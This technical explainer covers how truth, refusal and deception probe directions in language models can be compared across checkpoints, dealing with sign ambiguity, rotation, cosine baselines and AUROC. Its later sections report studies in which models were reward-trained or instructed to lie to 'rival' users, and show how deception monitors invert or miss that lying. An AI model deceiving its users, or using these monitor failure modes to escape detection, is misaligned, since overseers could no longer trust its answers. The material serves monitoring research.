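# When Safety-Relevant Directions Can Be Compared Across Models and Checkpoints: Sign, Rotation and Identifiability

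## Directions, probes and what "identifiable" means

A large language model represents text as vectors of numbers at each layer. Much safety research looks for directions in that vector space along which some property varies, such as whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or whether a reply is deceptive. Developers use these directions to build monitors, and compare them between two models or two versions of one model to judge whether training has changed how a model represents truth or harm. An old problem from statistics complicates these comparisons. Many methods determine a direction only up to a sign, a rotation or some wider set of transformations, so two directions can differ even when the models do not.

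### Activations and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position for a given input, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most work reads activations from the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs in a transformer. At each position the stream starts as the token's embedding. Each layer then adds the output of its attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a small feed-forward network (MLP):

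x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), and then xᵢ(next layer) = x′ᵢ + MLP(x′ᵢ)

The vector has d entries, where d is the model's width (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 for Qwen2.5-14B). A direction is a unit vector in this space with a chosen positive end. An axis is a line with no chosen positive end, so v and −v count as the same axis.

Two early findings made directions popular in safety work. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gave evidence that the larger LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a line. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one direction in each of 13 open chat models that largely controls whether the model refuses a request.

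Later work has qualified both. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested classifiers fitted to affirmative statements on the negated versions. The classifiers did no better than chance on any of six topics in Llama-2-7B but beat chance on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so more capable models seem more likely to have a consistent truth direction. For refusal, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. Deception probes are more recent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted linear classifiers to activations to detect strategic deception, and researchers now test such classifiers on AI agents that use tools.

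### Three ways to compute a direction

The simplest method needs two labelled sets of inputs. It takes the mean activation of each class, subtracts one from the other and scales the result to length one:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

This is the difference-of-means direction. Its sign depends on the labels, so swapping them reverses the vector. Arditi and colleagues computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, once for every layer and every position in the chat template after the user's instruction, and then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on held-out instructions. Marks and Tegmark instead used activations at the punctuation mark that ends a statement, and Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged activations over the last eight tokens of a prompt. Anyone comparing two directions should first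 check that both come from the same layer and position.

A probe is a linear classifier that reads a property of the input or output from activations. The usual one is logistic regression, which gives each activation the score w·x + b and converts that score into a probability:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖², where the last term penalises long weight vectors. The direction is w scaled to length one. Moving x at right angles to w does not change the score.

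The vector w is generally not parallel to the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a hypothetical case in which truth varies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not at right angles to it. Variation in the unrelated feature then affects any score taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel this effect, which improves classification but moves w off the truth direction, while the difference of means stays on it. Linear discriminant analysis is designed to produce a similar tilt. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, giving Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Two analysts with the same model and the same labels can therefore publish different "truth directions" without either making a mistake.

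Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels at all. Stack n activations as the rows of a matrix X, subtract the mean of each column, and apply the singular value decomposition (SVD):

X = U S Vᵀ

The columns of U and of V are orthonormal, and S is diagonal with entries s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The first column of V is the axis along which the activations vary most, and each later column is the axis of greatest remaining variation. The variance along column j is sⱼ²/(n − 1). Flipping the sign of a column of U and the corresponding column of V leaves the product unchanged, so the decomposition doesn't determine which end of an axis is positive. That choice comes from a software convention or from information the analyst adds afterwards.

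The formula also contains no term for truth or harm. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate in the top two components because they had built datasets in which little else varied. When they read activations at the last word instead of the punctuation mark, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" formed one cluster whether they were true or false.

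### Which changes the evidence cannot detect

A statistical parameter is identifiable when different values of it always produce different distributions of observable data, so that unlimited data would reveal it. For a direction, the question is which changes to it would leave all the evidence the same. If reversal is the only one, the direction is identifiable up to sign. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines identifiability by a set of permissible transformations, and notes that a smaller set generally requires stronger assumptions.

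Those assumptions can be easy to miss. Tsatsos fitted probes on at most 450 prompts, in models whose activations have at least 3,584 coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so at least 3,646 dimensions are orthogonal to every training activation, and adding a vector from any of them to w would not change any training score. The software still returns one answer because the penalty on ‖w‖ rules out components that don't affect the training scores, so the penalty, rather than the prompts, determines that part of w.

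The changes that matter for comparing directions have from one free parameter to millions. In the table, "rotation" means any orthogonal transformation, so it includes reflections.

| Change | Formula | Freedom | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | v becomes cv, with c > 0 | one number | the line, its positive end, the ranking of inputs |
| Sign | v becomes −v | one binary choice | the axis |
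| Rotation in a subspace | k axes V become VR, with R orthogonal | k(k − 1)/2 numbers | the subspace, but not the single axes |
| Rotation of the whole space | every x becomes Qx, with Q orthogonal | d(d − 1)/2 numbers, about 8.4 million at d = 4,096 | distances and angles between activations |
| Any invertible linear map | every x becomes Ax | d² numbers, about 16.8 million at d = 4,096 | what a linear classifier can read |

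*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys a similar hierarchy and adds shifting all activations by a constant vector. Combining this shift with an invertible linear map gives an affine map.

Changes of scale, sign or rotation within a subspace alter the reported directions but not the model's coordinates, whereas a rotation of the whole space, or any other invertible map, changes the coordinates. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹ leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A difference of means r then becomes Ar, while a probe's weights w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores. If A is a rotation, these two rules are the same and the angle between r and w is preserved. A general A does not preserve the angle, so a statement such as "the probe lies 40° from the difference of means" depends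 on the model's coordinates.

Researchers disagree about how much of this freedom a comparison should ignore. Some would ignore every invertible map, since a following linear layer can undo it. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued for ignoring only rotation and overall scale. They proved that a measure unaffected by invertible maps gives the same score to every full-rank set of activations once the width reaches the number of examples. They also noted that training by gradient descent depends on the relative scale of directions, and that networks with different random starts develop similar large principal components.

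*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows that if two models give identical output scores on all inputs, then under mild conditions their final-layer activations match up to an invertible affine map, and the outputs cannot narrow down that map any further. The two results are compatible, because outputs alone don't determine how the coordinates are stretched, while regularities of training supply some of the missing information but don't guarantee a match.

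Methods also differ in how precisely they recover known concepts. Mueller and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as many features of which only a few are active at once, on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. The features recovered these concepts up to a linear map but not up to sign and reordering, because a single concept was typically spread over about ten features.

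### Cosine similarity and AUROC

Cosine similarity, cos θ = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), is the standard measure for comparing two directions. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change it, but reversing one of them flips its sign, so only the absolute value matters when comparing axes.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the distribution of their cosine in an appendix. It has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the dimension of the space. For large d the distribution is close to normal, so the expected absolute cosine is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.035 for d = 512 and 0.012 for d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 in a model of width 4,096 is therefore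 far larger than expected by chance, even though the two directions are 84° apart.

The standard is often too lenient, because real activations do not fill their space evenly. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found that the cosines between input embeddings are mostly positive in almost all the models it examined, sometimes by a wide margin. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ran 200 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found only 59 dimensions with appreciable variance at the middle layer. Random directions in 59 dimensions have an expected absolute cosine of about 0.10, eight times the figure for the full width. This calculation is rough, because 200 prompts can reveal at most 200 dimensions. Control directions, computed in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, give a fairer baseline,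 and Tsatsos built 38 of them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared a difference of means with the first principal component for five traits in each of two models, and obtained cosines from −0.54 to +0.32. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the pair at −0.54, which they describe as pointing in nearly opposite directions, could equally have scored +0.54, the closest agreement in the set.

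A cosine also requires both vectors to be in the same coordinate system. Tsatsos divided the activations of both models by the same per-coordinate standard deviations before computing angles. On raw activations, the cosines within one model family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the data, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated them.

Researchers usually measure a probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Reversing the sign of the score swaps the order of every pair, so an AUROC of *a* becomes 1 − *a*. A probe that drops from 0.95 to 0.05 on a new model therefore separates the classes as well as before, but with its sign reversed. A drop to 0.5 means that the score no longer ranks positive cases above or below negative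 ones more often than chance.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it for that reason in a study of lie detection, but acknowledges that a deployed detector needs a strict limit on false positives. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positives under such a limit. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set for 2% false positives on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The true-positive and false-positive rates at the deployed threshold are the probe's operating point. Doubling every score, or adding a constant to it, leaves AUROC unchanged but can make the operating point much worse if the threshold stays the same.

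### Three kinds of comparison

How much freedom remains depends on how closely the two directions' coordinates correspond. Two fits on one model share every coordinate, so any disagreement between them comes from the method, the data or chance. A checkpoint is the saved weights of a model at one stage of training, including later fine-tuned versions. Two checkpoints with a common ancestor start from the same coordinates, but further training may move the activations, and no rule holds the coordinates in place. Independently trained models share no coordinates, so coordinate 17 in one has no counterpart in the other, and the models may differ in width. A cosine between their directions has no meaning until someone fits a map between the two spaces.

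A monitoring team wants something different from each kind of comparison. When it compares two fits on one model, it wants repeatability. If fresh prompts of the same kind yield a different direction with different scores, the team cannot attribute a later shift to training. When it compares two checkpoints, it wants to know whether a monitor built for the earlier one still works on the later one. It can use a frozen probe, which is fitted on one model and applied unchanged to the other. This takes less work than refitting the probe, which requires labelled prompts and new activations for every release. The angle between the two checkpoints' directions can be a misleading guide to whether the frozen probe still works. Tsatsos measured turns of 17° to 35° between base models and their successors, but the frozen probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set. When the models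 were trained independently, a team may want to carry a monitor over to another developer's system without labelling everything again, which only requires that the scores still separate the classes at a usable threshold. If it wants to claim that the two models represent harm in the same way, it must also justify the map between their coordinates.

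## The sign of a direction found without labels

Because PCA uses no labels, the sign of the vector it returns is arbitrary. A comparison of two checkpoints can therefore show a complete reversal when nothing has changed, or miss a real one.

### Why PCA fixes an axis and not a direction

The SVD writes a matrix as a sum of terms, one for each pair of left and right singular vectors. The proof that the signs are arbitrary takes two lines:

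X = U S Vᵀ = Σⱼ sⱼ uⱼ vⱼᵀ

(−uⱼ)(−vⱼ)ᵀ = uⱼ vⱼᵀ

Flipping the signs of uⱼ and vⱼ together therefore leaves X unchanged. PCA has the same symmetry, because the variance along v is vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix, and (−v)ᵀC(−v) = vᵀCv. Zhang (2015), in *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond*, proves that only the signs are undetermined when the nonzero singular values all differ (equal values also allow rotations). Each component's sign can be chosen independently, so ten components give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally valid sets of directions.

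Statistical packages choose the sign of a component by convention. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (Lau, 2026) compares three of these conventions, none of which depends on what the numbers measure. Stata makes the sum of a component's entries positive, Matlab makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive, and R's princomp function makes the first entry nonnegative.

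The choice of sign can change a published conclusion. Lau reanalysed a randomised trial of cash transfers in Ghana that had used PCA to combine six outcomes into an index of social distancing. In R, the sign of the transfers' estimated effect depended on which outcome was listed first, and the effect was significant at the 1% level in every case.

Activations have a fixed order of coordinates, so this accident is unlikely, but a small movement of the axis can have the same effect. Suppose the axis is (0.714, −0.700) at one checkpoint and (0.700, −0.714) at the next, about 1° away. Matlab's rule keeps the first vector and flips the second, whose largest entry in absolute value is negative, so the cosine between them is near −1. Stata's rule does the same, while R's flips neither. R's rule has a different weakness in a wide model, because it depends on a single coordinate whose typical size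 is 1/√d, or 0.016 at a width of 4,096. Lau proves that when the quantity a sign rule tests is close to zero, the usual normal approximation for the estimated effect fails. In his simulations, the estimates split into two clusters, one for each sign.

### Telling a reversal from a convention

Suppose PCA returns v₁ = (0.894, 0.447) at one checkpoint and v₂ = (−0.8, −0.6) at the next. Their cosine is −0.98. The axes are only about 10° apart, but the vectors point in nearly opposite directions. Any of the three software conventions would have returned (0.8, 0.6) for the second checkpoint, giving a cosine of +0.98, whether or not the model had changed.

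One labelled pair of prompts determines the sign of the direction found in each checkpoint. A team runs a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart through both checkpoints and subtracts the harmless activation from the harmful one to get d₁ and d₂. The team then checks which prompt scores higher along each checkpoint's unlabelled direction.

| | Convention only | Real reversal |
|---|---|---|
| d₁, first checkpoint | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
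| d₂, second checkpoint | (1.6, 1.2) | (−1.6, −1.2) |
| Score gap v₁·d₁ | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Score gap v₂·d₂ | −2 | 2 |
| Cosine once both vectors point towards harm | 0.98 | −0.98 |

In the middle column, the harmful prompt scores lower along v₂, so v₂ points towards harmlessness and the team should flip it. In the right-hand column, both vectors already point towards harm, and harmful prompts have moved to the opposite side of the space. The product (v₁·d₁)(v₂·d₂)(v₁·v₂) is positive for a difference in sign convention and negative for a reversal. Flipping v₁ or v₂ changes the sign of two factors, so the product doesn't depend on which signs the software returns.

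A single pair can give the wrong sign, because its two prompts also differ in topic and wording. The risk depends on how well the axis separates the classes. By the definition of AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair gives the right sign is the AUROC of the correctly oriented axis. At an AUROC of 0.9, one pair is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five independent pairs is right 99% of the time. At 0.6, the five-pair vote is right only 68% of the time.

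### How contrast-consistent search works

The same ambiguity affects contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding truth directions without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to recover what a model represents as true even when its output is false. CCS relies on a statement and its negation having opposite truth values.

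CCS takes a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and appends each answer in turn. This gives a contrast pair, with activations x⁺ for the version ending in "Yes" and x⁻ for the version ending in "No". The two versions differ in their final word and in whether the answer is correct. To remove the effect of the word, CCS subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each x⁺ and the mean of all the "No" activations from each x⁻. Without this step, a probe could satisfy the method's requirements just by detecting the final word.

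A linear probe then turns each centred activation into a probability that the statement is true, p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ is the same function as in logistic regression. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the two probabilities in a pair, training minimises the average over all pairs of two losses:

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the confidence loss pushes the smaller of them towards zero. Both are needed, because a probe could minimize the consistency loss alone by setting every probability to 0.5, or the confidence loss alone by setting every probability to zero. Burns and colleagues trained the probe from ten random starts and kept the one with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

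Across ten datasets and five models (excluding a sixth, T0, whose training data overlapped with the tests), CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. On the UnifiedQA model, adding a prefix full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

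### Why swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged

Replace θ and b by −θ and −b. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), every probability p becomes 1 − p, and the probe now calls true statements false and false statements true. The consistency loss becomes

((1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1)² = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²,

which equals the original. The confidence loss becomes min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². When p⁺ + p⁻ = 1, the two terms inside the minimum are p⁻ and p⁺, so this loss is unchanged too.

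The losses before and after the swap match only approximately when the probabilities don't add up to one. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.05 before the swap and 0.02 after it. The loss differs because the original probabilities add up to more than one. The difference would be the same if the "No" statement were the more likely one, so it can't show which statement is true. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) uses a version of the confidence loss that takes the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. That version is exactly the same after the swap.

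Burns and colleagues handled the sign ambiguity in their evaluations by scoring both labellings of each test set and reporting the better score. This uses one bit of information from the labels. It also means accuracy can't fall below 50%, so a probe that guesses at random on 400 test questions scores about 52% on average. And if an analyst chooses the labelling separately for each test set, a probe that reverses between datasets scores as well as one that keeps its sign. A monitoring team should choose the sign once, on separate labelled data, and keep it.

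They also described a way to find the sign without labels, at least in principle. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" in different clusters. One must be true and the other false, so "Paris is in France and Paris is in Spain" is false, and the cluster containing it is the false one. As a check, joining the two statements with "or" gives a true statement, which should fall in the other cluster. This works because "and" treats true and false differently, whereas negation only swaps them. The model must represent the truth of compound statements, and the probe must classify them correctly despite being trained on simple ones.

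*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for this kind of probing, adds learnable Platt scaling to avoid the sign ambiguity. Platt scaling replaces a probe's score z with az + c before converting it to a probability, so a negative a reverses the probe. Fitting a and c settles the sign only if the fit uses labels or other information that distinguishes true from false. Fitting them to the CCS loss alone would leave the sign ambiguous, because the signs of a and c can be reversed just as those of θ and b can.

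Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which takes the top principal component of the differences x⁺ − x⁻. It averaged 70.1%, close to CCS. EleutherAI, a research group that extended this method under the name VINC-S, explains why it works at all. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so the top component favours axes along which the two members of a pair vary in opposite ways, as truth should. It is still an eigenvector with an arbitrary sign, and EleutherAI chose the orientation that had the higher AUROC on labelled examples.

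### The present standing of CCS

Schouten and Bloem reran CCS on Llama-2-7B with nine datasets and 30 random starts for each. They read activations at the answer token and found 99% to 100% accuracy on three sets of simple statements, 93% on Amazon reviews and 87% on film reviews. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, mean accuracy was 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points across starts. The mean was 59% on COPA and 54% on RTE, two other reasoning datasets.

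Schouten and Bloem also found that the confidence loss matters for a reason other than excluding the all-0.5 solution, which was the reason Burns and colleagues gave. If that were its only effect, excluding the solution in other ways should work as well. Schouten and Bloem tried two ways together, holding θ at length one and removing the dimensions in which the training activations do not vary. With the consistency loss alone, accuracy on the five easier datasets was then 58% to 74%, against 87% to 100% for full CCS. With the confidence loss alone, it was 81% to 100%. Their explanation is that the confidence loss pushes θ towards axes of high variance. An axis with almost no variance satisfies the consistency loss trivially, because every probability along it is close to 0.5.

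They therefore replaced the two losses with an eigenproblem. If the rows of X⁺ and X⁻ hold the centred activations of the pairs, the method solves

(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)v = νv

and takes the eigenvector with the most negative ν, the axis along which paired activations vary most strongly in opposite ways. There is no random start. Accuracy almost exactly matched CCS where CCS was stable, and otherwise mostly fell between its best and worst runs. The eigenvalues also serve as a diagnostic. Where CCS was reliable, one eigenvalue stood out, and where it was erratic, several were of similar size. On COPA the leading eigenvector followed sentiment instead of truth, while the second predicted truth with 70% accuracy.

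Solving the eigenproblem removes the dependence on random starts, but the sign remains ambiguous because v and −v solve the same equation. Choosing the right sign also doesn't help if the axis is wrong. When Schouten and Bloem read activations at the final full stop on a dataset about cities, the top component of the differences scored 51% and the second scored 97%.

EleutherAI's results also justify modest expectations. The researchers trained probes on easy questions that a model answered truthfully and tested them on hard questions that the model had learned to answer wrongly. Averaged over layers, the best version of VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a difference of means and 0.611 for the plain top component. They called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The case for CCS is strongest when nobody can supply trustworthy training labels, and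 a team that can label a few hundred prompts has little reason to prefer it.

### Rules for choosing the sign

*Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2008) proposes taking the sign from the data. Bro's page for the accompanying code, *Sign correction in SVD and PCA*, describes the rule as pointing each singular vector the way most of the data vectors point, judged by the sum of their signed inner products with it. This is better motivated than setting the sign by one coordinate, and it needs no labels.

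How well it suits activations depends on the preprocessing. Without centring, the plain sum of projections equals n times v·x̄, so v ends up pointing towards the mean activation, which may have nothing to do with harm or truth. With centring, the plain sum is exactly zero. Squaring each projection while keeping its sign avoids that problem, but the result then depends on the mix of classes. Suppose a fraction q of the prompts are harmful and the two classes form tight clusters a distance δ apart along v, with v pointing towards harm. The average signed square is

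q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)δ².

The expression is positive when q is below one half, so the rule points v towards whichever class is rarer. If a team evaluates one checkpoint on 10% harmful prompts and the next on 90%, the rule gives opposite signs even if the model hasn't changed. At q = 0.5 the projections are symmetric, the expression is zero, and noise determines the sign. Safety researchers often balance their classes, as Burns and colleagues did, so this failure is common.

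With labels, the simplest way to choose the sign of a direction v is to compare mean projections. EasySteer (Xu, Mei et al., 2025), a library for steering models by adding vectors to their activations, flips v if positive examples have a lower mean projection on it than negative ones. This is the same as requiring v to have a positive cosine with the difference of means (positive minus negative). Choosing the sign is a single binary decision, so it requires far fewer labels than estimating a whole direction.

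The rule becomes unreliable when v is nearly perpendicular to the difference of means. If the class means differ by 0.1 standard deviations along v, the rule picks the wrong sign about 31% of the time with 50 examples per class and about 1% of the time with 1,000. Outliers can also cause errors. Suppose every negative example scores 0, and five positive examples score 1, 1, 1, 1 and −10. The positive mean is −1.2, so the rule flips v, although four of the five positives rank above every negative. Choosing the orientation with an AUROC above 0.5 avoids this error. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the axis may have no meaningful sign for that property.

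A language model can supply the labels when nobody knows in advance what an axis represents. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that samples 30 completions of a prompt, runs PCA on their activations and shows a second model the texts from each end of an axis. The second model names the property that distinguishes them, judges which end has more of it and rates how coherent the contrast is. If the positive end has less of the property, the software flips the axis.

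Mallavarapu and Gu warn that the labels may be wrong and that an axis may mix several properties. In their study, 16 users gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 to the statement that the sliders changed only what their labels described. When checkpoints are compared, the labelling model might also name an axis "formality" at one checkpoint and "casualness" at the next, and both names could be correct while the two vectors point in opposite directions. A team should fix the property's name first and ask only which end has more of it.

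### Absolute cosines and unaligned averages

Many analysts avoid choosing a sign by reporting the absolute value of the cosine. This is correct for comparing two axes, but it does not show whether two directions point the same way. In the two-checkpoint example, the absolute cosine is 0.98 whether the sign flip comes from convention or from a real reversal. After a real reversal, a probe frozen at the first checkpoint would rank harmful prompts below harmless ones at the second, even though the reported similarity is 0.98. If labels are available, it is better to orient both vectors first and report the signed cosine. A difference-of-means direction already has an orientation, so taking its absolute cosine only discards information.

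The opposite mistake occurs when analysts average vectors without aligning their signs. They may measure an axis's stability with the bootstrap, which means repeatedly resampling the prompts with replacement and recomputing the axis each time. Suppose every resample gives the same axis, but 60 of 100 vectors are v and 40 are −v. Their average is 0.2v. With an even split the average is zero, and an analyst could conclude that a perfectly stable axis is noise.

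Flipping each vector to have a positive cosine with a reference vector prevents this cancellation, but it can make unrelated vectors appear to agree. For 1,000 random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the absolute cosine with the reference is about 0.012 on average. After flipping, these small components all have the same sign and add up, while the rest largely cancel, so the mean vector has a cosine of about 0.37 with the reference. Averaging the matrices vvᵀ, which are the same for v and −v, and taking the top eigenvector gives a mean axis without a reference vector. To test whether the direction is stable, the analyst should instead orient each resampled vector with labelled prompts and count how many still point the opposite way.

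## When labels leave the meaning of the positive end open

Labels set which end of an axis is positive on the data they cover, but they leave open what a high score means on other data, because another property may match the labels throughout the training data. Truth probes are especially prone to this problem. When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained only on honest answers could be detecting either.

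### A game with two matching labels

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game that separates the two. The system prompt states a secret bit. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and gives a rival the opposite value. In the main version, the user's message also contains a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter. The letters change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

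Each trial has a true bit t and a prescribed answer a, which the game rewards. On ally trials a = t, and on rival trials a = 1 − t. Jayabahu calls the complete agreement on ally trials "perfect aliasing". Logistic regression uses only the activations and the labels, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe have the same weights when both are trained on ally trials.

The two AUROCs of this one probe on rival trials must therefore add up to one. On those trials the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so the positive and negative classes trade places. This has the same effect on AUROC as reversing the score:

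A_answer = 1 − A_truth.

A truth probe that scores 0.006 on rival trials is also an answer probe that scores 0.994. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model. A truth probe can therefore score far below chance while the model still represents the truth.

### Results on rival trials

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial, then fitted probes to predict the true bit from activations at the last token before the model's answer. The ally-fit probe used only ally trials, and the mixed-fit probe used both ally and rival trials. On held-out rival trials, the ally-fit probe had a mean AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer across three training runs, while the mixed-fit probe scored 1.000 in all three.

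The same contrast appeared in other models, including some that were not trained on the game and had only a system prompt with instructions to deceive rivals ("instructed" in the table).

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fit AUROC | Mixed-fit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
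| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained with corrected rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The ally-fit probe did not invert in the last two models. Each had learned to give rivals the same value whatever the true bit was, so about half of its answers to them were false. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, so a probe that tracked it would have inverted. The result is consistent with a probe that partly tracks the model's own answer, although the paper doesn't test this directly.

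How often a model lies does not by itself predict inversion. An instructed Mistral-7B lied on every rival trial in a simpler version of the game, yet its ally-fit probe scored 0.970. That model also told allies the truth only 53% of the time. Among the recorded models that told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, no final-layer ally-fit probe scored above 0.056.

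Inversion can also happen suddenly during training. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the final-layer ally-fit score stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals more than 90% of the time. In two of the runs, the score then fell below 0.1 within two checkpoints of its first drop. Probes at a middle layer decoded the bit with at least 0.86 accuracy throughout. A team that compared only the final layers of an early and a late checkpoint could easily conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

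### Why the mixed-fit probe is a different direction

In the four reward-trained models that Jayabahu compared, the final-layer cosine between the ally-fit probe and the probe fit with rival labels was between 0.53 and 0.59, which puts the directions 54° to 58° apart. The rival labels therefore did not merely reverse the ally-fit probe, since that would give a cosine of −1. A reversed ally-fit probe would also rank ally trials backwards.

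A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this can happen. Let T and A be +1 or −1 according to the true bit and the model's answer, and suppose that a late layer holds the activation (T, 1.5A). On ally trials A = T, so the difference of means points along (1, 1.5). On rival trials A = −T, and the score along that direction is

T − 1.5 × 1.5T = −1.25T,

which ranks every rival trial backwards. The direction (1, 0) reads T correctly for both roles. Its cosine with (1, 1.5) is 1/√3.25 = 0.55.

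Two directions can therefore have a clearly positive cosine, agree on all the labelled data and still rank all the rival trials in opposite orders. In the example, the ally-fit direction inverts whenever the answer has a larger coordinate than the truth. This could explain why the real probes failed only in later layers, where the model is preparing its answer. No inversion occurs if the model always gives rivals the same answer, because the second coordinate is then constant on those trials.

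The evidence that mixed-fit probes work for both roles is indirect, because Jayabahu did not keep the probes' scores on held-out ally trials. The mixed-fit probes were also trained on about 700 examples and the ally-fit probes on about 350, and the paper includes no comparison at equal size. The two labels agree on every ally trial, so more ally trials could not have separated them. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels rather than from the larger training set.

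The most important limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. To check this, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit from a comparison. For example, given one queue of 74 items and another of 21, the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fit probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at layer 24. A probe for a stated bit in the reward-trained model had reached 1.000 by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. However, the instructed model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials, and the ally-fit probe fell no lower than 0.374. Three attempts to train a model to deceive about an inferred bit failed, so the near-zero scores come only from games with a stated bit.

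### Refitting can produce a reversal

An apparent reversal can also come from refitting the probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different system prompts telling it how to treat rivals, without changing its weights. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference prompt, applied it unchanged to the other 14 prompts, and compared it with new probes fitted on ally trials under each prompt.

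The refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while the frozen probe never scored below 0.875. The gap was largest under a prompt that required lying on every rival request. With this prompt, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Anyone who looked only at the refitted probes would have reported a reversal that depended on the prompt.

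The frozen probe isn't always the better measure. When Jayabahu applied a mixed-fit probe from the stated-bit game to the inferred-bit game, its score fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model. A refitted probe reached 1.000, so the information was present, but the old direction no longer decoded it correctly.

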